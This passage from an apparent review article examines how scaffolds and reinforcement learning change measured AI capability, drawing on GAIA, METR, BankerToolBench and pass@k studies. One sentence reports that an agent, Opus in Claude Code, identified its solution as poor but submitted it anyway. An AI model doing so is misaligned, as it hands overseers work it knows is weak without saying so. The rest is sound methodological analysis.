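This conversion treats a gain on one benchmark as if the model had improved at everything, which is often false for a tool or a narrow round of fine-tuning. A better procedure would test the augmented system on several benchmarks and place it separately on the scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the published index instead takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. The resulting value includes whichever settings helped, and there is no separate value for the model without them. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reconstruction, enters each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker, and the same approach could work for scaffolds.

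Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the underlying scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, so part of the difference between two models' scores may be due to their scaffolds. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope and recalculating the models' scores from benchmarks in a single field, such as software engineering.

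Ho and colleagues also related capability to training compute, which gives another way to estimate compute-equivalent gains. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, capability rose in proportion to the natural logarithm of training compute, with slopes k of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20. A capability gain of ΔC is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(ΔC/k). On their original scale, which uses much smaller numbers than the ECI, GPT-4o scored 1.77 and o1 at its high setting scored 2.28. With the three slopes, this difference of 0.51 is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 70, 17 and 13, respectively. Ho and colleagues trust the lowest slope least, but had no strong reason to exclude it. As in the verifier case, the slope is in the exponent, so moderate uncertainty about it makes the result very uncertain.

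Expressing a gain as a change in time horizon doesn't require comparing the system with a hypothetical larger model. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long skilled people need for the task. Anyone can measure a model's time horizon in two different scaffolds and report, for example, that the second doubles it. This suits agents, for which the compute-equivalent gain often has no meaning. But it requires tasks that people have been timed on, and it is of little use for measuring additions that mainly improve answers to short questions.

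Researchers can also estimate time horizons from the index, though less reliably. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well across models, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their formula, the difference between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds to tasks about 6.6 times as long. But the formula comes from comparing different models, and it may not hold for one model before and after an addition. For example, a scaffold that improves file handling might let an agent finish longer tasks but leave its score on a science exam unchanged.

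*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on such scales need not represent equal amounts of capability, because the assumptions of the statistical model determine the size of the ECI's intervals, much as they do for IQ. The direction of a result can depend less on the choice of scale than its size does. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, measured gaps between models in ECI points and repeated the analysis with two other scales. Its first main result had the same sign on all three.

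## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

In a 2024 test, METR measured a gain of 8 percentage points from its own scaffold work, which was too small to rule out chance. Several teams have since run larger versions of this experiment, giving one model the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. Their results range from no detectable difference to a difference of 100 percentage points, though the 100-point result came from a single task.

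### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. Starace publicly registered the predictions and analysis plan before collecting data, which leaves less room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant. A question may require searching the web, working with an attached file and reasoning through several steps, and a program can check the answer. The study used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of three levels, and 86 from Level 2.

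The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from most to least capable), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts at every question in every scaffold. This came to 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error. The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, a single loop. The model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer.
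- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps but has no tools. The actor carries them out and submits an answer. The rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, and the planner then revises the plan.
- Planner-then-executor, which has two phases. The model first writes a detailed plan without tools. It then receives that plan in a fresh prompt, with tools, and follows it to an answer. Nobody reviews the answer or revises the plan.

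Starace's main measure is the scaffold gap, a model's accuracy in its best scaffold minus its accuracy in its worst. At Level 2, Opus answered 84% of the questions correctly in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% in ReAct, a gap of 28 points. These figures exclude the runs that a software fault cut short. The fault affected 314 runs, all with Anthropic models, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points.

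| Gap in percentage points | Level 1, faulty runs count as failures | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, faulty runs count as failures | Level 2, faulty runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

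A gap calculated this way can't be negative, and random variation will usually make it positive even when the three scaffolds are equally good. Judging from the confidence intervals for pairs of scaffolds, chance alone would give GPT-5.5 a gap of about 4 points at Level 2. The observed gap of 5.8 points is barely larger, and no two scaffolds differ significantly for that model. The Level 2 gaps for Haiku and Gemini are too large for chance to explain.

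Starace also tested for an interaction between scaffold and model by fitting two regressions to the individual runs. Both predict the log-odds of a correct answer from the scaffold, the model, the level and the question. In the simpler regression, changing the scaffold shifts the log-odds equally for every model. In the other, the shifts can differ between models, which takes eight more parameters. The test statistic is twice the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of how well the regression fits. It would be about 8 without an interaction, but it was 83 with faulty runs counted as failures and 122 with them removed. Three attempts at one question are less independent than the regressions assume, but even a third of 83 would be significant.

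One of the four predictions held fully. Starace expected at least one model to show a gap of at least 10 points at Level 1, and Haiku's gap was 23 points. Another prediction was that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. The Level 2 part held only for the Anthropic models. Excluding faulty runs, Planner-Actor-Rater's lead at Level 2 was 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. It was only 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and neither of those leads was significant.

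Planner-then-executor did not show the predicted special advantage on questions with attached documents. Only one of ten combinations of model and level supported the prediction, and it no longer did after Starace removed the faulty runs. Only 16 questions had attached documents, so the test gave weak evidence for or against the prediction.

Starace had also expected Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 to have smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku, because a more capable model should depend less on its scaffold. Starace considers this refuted, since Opus had the largest gap of all at Level 2 with faulty runs excluded. But the average gap at Level 2 was smaller for the three stronger models (17 points) than for Sonnet and Haiku (24 points), as predicted. It was also smaller with faulty runs counted as failures (12 points against 15). Five models are too few to establish a trend, and the case against the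 prediction rests mainly on Opus, whose gap is also the least certain.

### What the 28 points consist of

The fault occurred when Anthropic's web-fetching service returned an error code that the surrounding software did not recognise. At Level 2, it ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in Planner-Actor-Rater and 53 in planner-then-executor. It ended none in ReAct, which used a different web tool. Counting these runs as failures lowers two scaffolds' scores because of a technical fault. Removing them means assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is doubtful. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed earlier tool calls to save space, so it probably affected long runs on hard questions more often.

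Planner-Actor-Rater's lead over ReAct is 14 points if all 43 of its faulty runs would have failed without the fault, and 31 points if all would have succeeded. If they would have succeeded as often as Opus did in ReAct, the lead is 23 points.

The difference in tools is a bigger problem for measuring what the loop contributes. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct ran with its original set, which included a web browser but no text editor. The other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools.

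Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loop. At Level 2, Opus's results differed by 4 points when faulty runs counted as failures and by 1 point when they were removed, and neither difference is significant. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 also showed no clear difference. The loop did make a clear difference for the other two of the five models. Haiku scored at least 20 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Opus's 28 points may come more from its web tool than from planning or review.

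The original plan was to run every model with its reasoning mode on, but Starace turned it off because pilot runs had shown that reasoning costs were hard to predict. A model that reasons at length before acting already does some planning and checking, so a separate planner or rater would probably add less to it. So the gaps may be larger than users of the same models would see with reasoning on.

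### Commercial scaffolds and the time horizon

In February 2026, METR addressed a common objection to its measurements. It usually tests models in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, but developers have put much more work into commercial programming scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If models perform much better in these, METR's published figures are too low.

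Starace's Planner-Actor-Rater is based on Triframe, but Triframe works differently. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several others rate the proposals. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both commercial scaffolds come with long prompts that include instructions to keep a to-do list.

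METR compared time horizons instead of accuracy. To estimate a system's time horizon, it fits a curve to the decline in success as tasks get longer. In a simple form of the curve, the odds of success on a task that takes people time t are

(h/t)^b

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length. Suppose b is 0.9. Doubling the time horizon then multiplies the odds by about 1.9, which raises the chance of success on a task at the old horizon from 50% to 65%. On the same scale, Opus's rise from 56% to 84% on GAIA would correspond to a time horizon nearly five times as long, and the 14-point version to roughly a doubling. GAIA questions are a different kind of task, so this only gives an idea of the sizes involved.

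METR ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. For each model, it recalculated both time horizons on repeated bootstrap samples and counted how often the commercial scaffold (Claude Code or Codex) gave the longer one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is well short of statistical significance. These percentages do not show how large a difference the test could have missed, so any of the scaffolds could still have a modest advantage.

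The token limits, 8 million per run for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, could have lowered the commercial scaffolds' scores. METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens used so far, counting unfinished runs as failures, and found that the score for Opus in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. It measured Opus in Claude Code again with a limit of 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

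METR also cautioned that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming, might do much better in Codex, though it doubts that the model would more than double the time horizon. METR's versions of the commercial scaffolds were rough, and a prompt telling the agent not to give up early might have helped. Most importantly, developers build these products for people who check in during the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to respond. In one run, Opus in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

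The comparison was also harder for the commercial scaffolds than it may appear, because each was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for the model it used. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

### How weak the worst scaffold is

METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. The gap between scaffolds can be far larger if one barely works with the model, as happened in a test of small models that run on personal computers. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four such models on 18 tasks, using their own scaffold, also called Mingbird, and three others. Each task required the agent to produce files, which a program scored with partial credit.

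| Score out of 100 | 2 billion weights | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 82.1 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Goose | 27.1 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 67.9 |
| OpenCode | 1.7 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 89.6 |
| agent-mini | 24.7 | 70.6 | 57.6 | 9.2 |

The best and worst scaffolds are 80 points apart with the smallest model and 85 points apart with the largest. However, Wang and Huang attribute agent-mini's score of 9.2 with the largest model to a failure to connect properly with the model. Mingbird leads the runner-up by 55 points with the smallest model, 7 with the next, 13 with the third and 5 with the largest. Only the 55-point lead remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

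The agents scored poorly with the smallest model mostly because they left work unattempted. Of the 54 runs with that model in the three rival scaffolds, 31 scored zero and 53 stopped within two minutes, although each had at least 90 minutes. Mingbird checks the files in the working directory and prevents the model from finishing if something is missing. To measure the effect of such safeguards, Wang and Huang switched off five of the six that act when the model tries to finish, on 18 new tasks with three runs each. The average score fell from 86.1 to 71.0, a loss of 15 points (95% interval 6 to 25).

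They also added an instruction to the task text in all four scaffolds, telling the model to verify its work and continue if anything was missing. Mingbird's lead over Goose remained at 52 points, so the written reminder did not replace a check that the software carries out.

Wang and Huang designed both the winning scaffold, Mingbird, and the tasks, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation. They also found that Mingbird came first or tied for first in all three parts of τ²-bench, an outside benchmark. But with the smallest model, a later version of Mingbird scored 13 points lower than the original on nine of their own tasks, so even its developers did not reliably preserve its advantage.

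Goose and OpenCode also appear in two studies of much larger models. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, built 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as financial models and presentations, which took people five hours on average. An automated judge checked each result against about 150 criteria. The team ran two models in three scaffolds:

| Average score, % of weighted criteria | OpenHands | OpenCode | Goose |
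|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 56.7 |

Goose and OpenCode scored 34 points apart with Wang and Huang's 4-billion-weight model, but less than one point apart with either model in this study. Partial credit may hide some differences, because two agents can meet the same number of criteria when only one produces a usable result. The study does not report how often each scaffold produced usable results.

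In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Vats and Golev tested the same three scaffold families on 50 programming tasks, using Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. For either model, pass rates in any two scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Eight points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study could not have detected small effects.

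A scaffold helps most when it does something the model can't do itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows an extreme case with a task in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable source. One scaffold used its own code to retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result, and all seven models received a perfect score. In a minimal scaffold that left these steps to the model, four models still had perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged 40%, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. The fuller scaffold therefore added between 0 and 100 percentage points, depending on the model. This comes from one task with five runs per model and scaffold, but it shows how a scaffold can produce a large gain while hiding the differences between models.

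### Model family

Starace attributes the uneven benefit of Planner-Actor-Rater to model family, since it clearly beat ReAct only with Anthropic's models. Haiku and Opus both gained, even though they are far apart in capability. However, Planner-Actor-Rater searched the web with each provider's own search service where one was available. Anthropic's models may have gained more because Anthropic's search was a bigger improvement on the browser in ReAct.

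Other experiments do not show a consistent family effect. In METR's preliminary result, Opus 4.5, also an Anthropic model, did better with the simple ReAct loop than with the more elaborate Triframe. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) had agents convert data from eight neuroscience papers into a common format, with three runs per paper. Replacing Claude Code and Codex with a general scaffold called Terminus had no significant effect on the Claude Opus model's score but lowered the GPT model's. This suggests that the GPT model benefited from its developer's scaffold, Codex, whereas in METR's test GPT-5 did no better with Codex and perhaps did worse.

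The evidence suggests that a scaffold's gain depends on the model it is used with, but it doesn't support a rule for predicting this effect from the developer's name. A scaffold's gain with one model is therefore weak evidence about its gain with another. Zhang and Branson found clearer gains from newer models and better prompts than from the choice of scaffold.

### Type of task

GAIA questions depend heavily on finding information on the web, so changing the search tool can matter a great deal. Programming tasks mostly need a terminal and a way to edit files, which every serious programming scaffold provides. This would explain why Starace found larger gaps than METR or Vats and Golev. Difficulty also mattered for Gemini, whose gap was 6 points at Level 1 and 17 at Level 2 with the same scaffolds and tools, but GPT-5.5's gap hardly changed.

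Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested three models in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown compounds, in more than 25,000 runs. They estimated that the model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success. The environment and the scope of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

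These percentages may understate how much the scaffold matters to a user, because variance depends on the square of a difference. Suppose three models score 30, 50 and 70, and one of two scaffolds always adds 10 points. The models contribute a variance of about 267 and the scaffolds 25, so the scaffolds' share is less than a tenth of the models' share, although many users would care about 10 points. The shares also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Ríos-García and colleagues tested models as different as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their scaffolds were both simple loops, ReAct and a version with structured tool calls. Their result is weak evidence about scaffolds that add planning, review or checks on the finished work.

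A second experiment in the same study gives better evidence on how the type of task matters. The team gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run, which is a very strong form of help. In domains where the main difficulty was carrying out a known procedure, such as training a model to predict material properties, agents needed only one or two successful steps to beat the usual result. For identifying compounds, analysing unknown solutions and planning chemical syntheses, only a nearly complete record helped. A scaffold can supply procedure, so it should add more to the first kind of task. Wang and Huang's results fit this, since many of their small models' failures came from not starting, continuing or checking the work.

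Zhang and colleagues appear to contradict Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that the scaffold has a small effect. They ran three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 26.7 points and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%.

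But each combination covered only 15 tasks, attempted once, so the 26.7-point difference amounts to four tasks. Even if the better scaffold had solved four more tasks and lost none, a sign test would give p = 0.125, which is not significant. The variance shares are also uncertain, because with 180 runs in all, chance alone would produce shares of about 1.7% for four scaffolds and 1.1% for three models. Zhang and colleagues present the numbers only as estimates, and the numbers are consistent with the scaffold and the model having no effect. Separating the type of task from the quality of the scaffold would require testing many scaffolds on many benchmarks, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does.

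### Budget, and whether the outcome is accuracy or cost

Tight budgets do not explain the large gaps. In Starace's study, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 question, against 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. It also produced the most text and took the longest, yet it had the lowest Level 2 score for four of the five models. The agents in Wang and Huang's rival scaffolds mostly stopped with nearly all of their time unused. Quadrupling the tokens for Claude Code barely changed METR's result.

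How the agents used their budgets may matter more. At Level 2, ReAct still reached a correct answer in 38% of the runs in which a tool call failed, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. Starace suggests that the rater catches errors and that a written plan survives a failed step, but did not test either explanation.

Token use differs far more between scaffolds than accuracy does. Vats and Golev found that one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another with the same model. Pass rates were close, so nearly all of this gap comes from the number of tokens the agents used rather than the number of tasks they solved. The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and each scaffold's pattern held for both models. Goose runs tended to fail because of faulty reasoning, OpenHands runs because of poor verification or the turn limit,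 and OpenCode runs because idle turns used up the time.

In BankerToolBench, GPT-5.2 took 1.8 times as long per task in OpenHands as in OpenCode and scored slightly lower. For Gemini at Level 2 of GAIA, planner-then-executor was 11 points more accurate than Planner-Actor-Rater and also cost less, at about $0.23 per correct answer compared with $0.41. Starace calculated these costs from token counts and list prices, and warns that actual bills would differ.

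A tight token limit can lower the score of a scaffold that uses more tokens. Suppose a model solves half of a set of tasks with either of two scaffolds, but uses 100,000 tokens per task with the first and 4 million with the second. The scaffolds score the same under a limit of 10 million tokens per task, but under a limit of 200,000 the second may solve almost nothing. An evaluator who sets generous limits, as METR did, will tend to find small scaffold effects, while a company that sets tight limits because it pays for every token may find large ones with the same model and tasks.

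## What reinforcement learning adds to its starting model

A tester can switch off a scaffold to see what it contributes. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights, so researchers have to infer its contribution from the answers the model gives before and after training. They agree that RL makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but disagree about whether it lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

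### One attempt against hundreds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which they gave RL models and their base models hundreds of attempts at each problem instead of one. For mathematics, they compared pretrained-only Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model with versions that other teams had trained by RL. The base and RL models received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The team also tested models on programming problems and questions about images.

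The RL models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. The base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and overtook the RL models on every benchmark at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. Other RL models led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

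A small example shows how a base model can overtake an RL model as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance on the other 20. RL raises the chance to 60% on 50 of the 80 and lowers it to zero on the remaining 30. With one attempt per problem, the RL model solves 30 problems on average and the base model solves 4. With 20 attempts, the base model solves about 51 and the RL model 50. With 128 attempts, the base model solves nearly all 80, while the RL model still solves 50.

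Yue and colleagues interpret their results to mean that RL helps a model make better use of abilities it already has. If RL had taught new ways of reasoning, the RL model should have solved more problems than its base model when both had many attempts, but it solved fewer. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RL model's solutions, and concluded that it could already have written them. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Models trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, often solved problems that their base models did not.

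The training method helps to explain this pattern. In GRPO, the RL method behind most of these models, the model makes a group of attempts at each practice problem, and each attempt gets a weight

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive weights more probable and attempts with negative weights less so. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. But if all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems therefore give the model almost nothing to learn from. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer. Meanwhile, training on easier problems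 makes the model's answers more alike, and some rare solutions to hard problems can disappear.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given many attempts is also more likely to be right by luck. Several of these studies use the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 12% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 128 guesses, and a 64% chance in 1,024.

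Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. In these checks, the base model relied on luck no more than the RL model did, although six AIME problems is a very small sample. The objection applies less to the programming results, since a guess almost never passes a full set of software tests.

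In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind it, are correct. Reading hundreds of thousands of solutions by hand would take too long, so they used another language model, with 8 billion weights, to judge them and checked its reliability on a sample. They compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by RL. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, but on CoT-Pass@K the RL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

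They also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions contain correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that faulty reasoning gives it 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. Training pushes the model towards correct reasoning because solutions that contain it get an average weight of (0.90 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.46, while the others get about −0.36.

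This proof is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account. If a model never reasons correctly about a problem, training has no correct reasoning to reinforce, so the proof describes a shift towards something the model already does. The RL model's lead at 1,024 attempts is stronger evidence for a new ability, because it means the RL model found valid solutions to some problems that the base model probably did not solve in as many attempts. However, this result comes from one pair of models and relies on an automatic judge. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, the error helps the model with more lucky answers, presumably the base model. The judge could also hurt the base model by rejecting valid reasoning that is untidily written, since that model has had no training in presenting solutions.

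### When pass@k does rise

In 2026, two teams reported that RL can raise pass@k as well as pass@1, though each changed the usual training process. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied RL directly to copies saved along the way. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they applied supervised fine-tuning before RL, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning causes the narrowing that others had blamed on RL.

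That explanation does not fit the earlier results well, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to RL and still narrowed. The number of attempts may matter more, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also applied RL directly to a pretrained-only model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Their RL model still led by more than 8 points at 64 attempts per problem, and the lead disappeared only at 256. A test that ended at 32 attempts would have counted this as expansion. Bansal and colleagues also found smaller gains on harder problems, and their reported scores leave out some runs from the earliest copies in which RL failed.

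Cai and colleagues tried to make the hardest problems useful for training. They gave the model 256 attempts at each practice problem to find the problems near the limit of its ability. A stronger model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of the hardest problems, some just within this limit and some just beyond it, and the researchers fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times with each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

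The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across these models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems in total. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the base models had solved.

The 9.8-point gain cannot be attributed to RL alone, because each round also included worked solutions from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues had already found that this kind of training, used here in a small amount, extends a model's abilities. Cai and colleagues compared the full method with the base model and with ordinary RL, but not with fine-tuning on the stronger model's solutions alone. Their base scores are also surprisingly low. Their Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and 23.3% within 256 attempts, whereas the pretrained-only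 version of Qwen3-8B tested by Zhang and colleagues solved 20.0% in one attempt. An unsuitable prompt or a tight token limit might explain the difference. If so, part of the gain could come from the model learning to give its answer in the expected form.

The average effect of ordinary RL hides large differences between models. With the same method and source of practice problems, RL raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 points for a LLaMA model. A general claim that RL widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve will therefore be wrong for some models.

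### Dividing a gain into three parts

The studies above vary the number of attempts, but every attempt also has a token limit, which can cut a model off before it answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates the effect of this limit from the rest of what RL adds. It compares 20 published RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. Each model made eight attempts at every problem, under several token limits, on 300 physics problems and on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Two further sets served as checks.

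If f is the share of attempts that finish within the limit and r is the share of finished attempts that are right, a model's score is f × r. A change in the score then has two parts:

finishing = (f_RL − f_base) × r_RL

reliability = f_base × (r_RL − r_base)

A third part, reach, covers problems that only one of the models can solve. Let U be the set of problems on which the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and let U′ be the same set for the RL model. With n problems in total and s for a model's success rate on one problem,

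reach = (sum of s_RL over U − sum of s_base over U′) / n

The second sum corrects for chance, since a model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. If the two models were equally capable, each would by chance solve some problems on which the other failed eight times, and the two sums would roughly cancel. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems outside U, then adds the second sum back to reliability so that the three parts add up to the whole gain.

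Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the base model fails all eight attempts on 10 of them.

| | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 10 problems in U | 0% | 20% |
| Attempts finished on the other 90 | 60% | 80% |
| Finished attempts that are right | 50% | 60% |
| Score on the other 90 | 30% | 48% |
| Score on all 100 | 27.0% | 45.2% |

The gain is 18.2 points. Finishing contributes 0.9 × 0.20 × 0.60, or 10.8 points, reliability contributes 0.9 × 0.60 × 0.10, or 5.4 points, and reach contributes 2 points from the 10 problems in U. If the RL model fails all eight attempts on five of the other problems, where the base model is right 30% of the time, reach loses 1.5 points and falls to 0.5. The total gain is still 18.2 points, so reliability rises to 6.9. The order of the calculation matters here, as it did for fine-tuning and scaffolds. Reversing the order of finishing and reliability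 would reduce finishing's contribution from 10.8 points to 9.0.

### What the 20 models gained

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. This figure counts losses as well as gains and leaves out reach. The share was 71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500. The base models often ran out of tokens under these limits, finishing between 12% and 65% of their physics attempts, depending on the model. Yang's explanation is that an unfinished answer gets no reward however good its reasoning is, so when many attempts run out of tokens, a model can get more reward simply by finishing in time.

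A model that runs out of tokens might also be unable to solve the problem. To test this, Yang picked problems where the RL model finished more often and scored higher than its base model at 4,000 tokens, using half of the attempts to choose the problems and the other half to score them. At that limit, the RL model scored 68% on these problems and the base model scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base model scored 80%. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the RL model scored 65% and the base model 38%, which rose to 59% with 64,000 tokens. Most of the base model's shortfall on these problems was therefore due to the token limit.

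The picture changes at the token limit that each developer had used in training. For only four of the 20 RL models did the base model still run out of tokens often. The average contributions on physics, in percentage points, were:

| | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four models whose base often ran out of tokens | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| The other sixteen | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| All twenty | 1.7 | 2.6 |

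Reach added another 0.3 points on average. The figure of 0.2 points for reliability in the first row is probably an underestimate, because the problems that an RL model newly finishes tend to be hard, which lowers its success rate on finished attempts. On problems that both models nearly always finished, the first four models gained 2.1 points in reliability.

Some of the reliability gain comes from the way models present their answers. In a random sample of 40 problems where the RL model was right more often, 12 of the differences were only in the form of the answer or how the checking program graded it. On the other 28, a language model identified 26 steps that had made the difference, and a second search found all of them in the base model's other attempts. In its wrong solutions, the base model often stated the right step but failed to carry it through. No person checked these findings,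 but they fit the view that RL mostly makes existing skills more dependable.

The token limit can determine whether RL appears to help. QuestA and two Polaris models, all trained with long limits, scored lower than their base models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the limits used in their training. RL had taught them to write longer answers, which put them at a disadvantage under the tighter limit. Yang recommends comparing an RL model with its base at or above the training limit, and publishing the share of finished attempts next to the score.

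### Whether eight attempts can show a limit

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of Yang's four sets of problems. What this shows about new ability depends on the definition, which counts a problem as unsolved after eight failed attempts. A model with a 31% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 5% of the time, so eight failures can't rule out a fairly high success rate. By the same 5% standard, 256 failures in a row would rule out success rates above about 1.2% per attempt.

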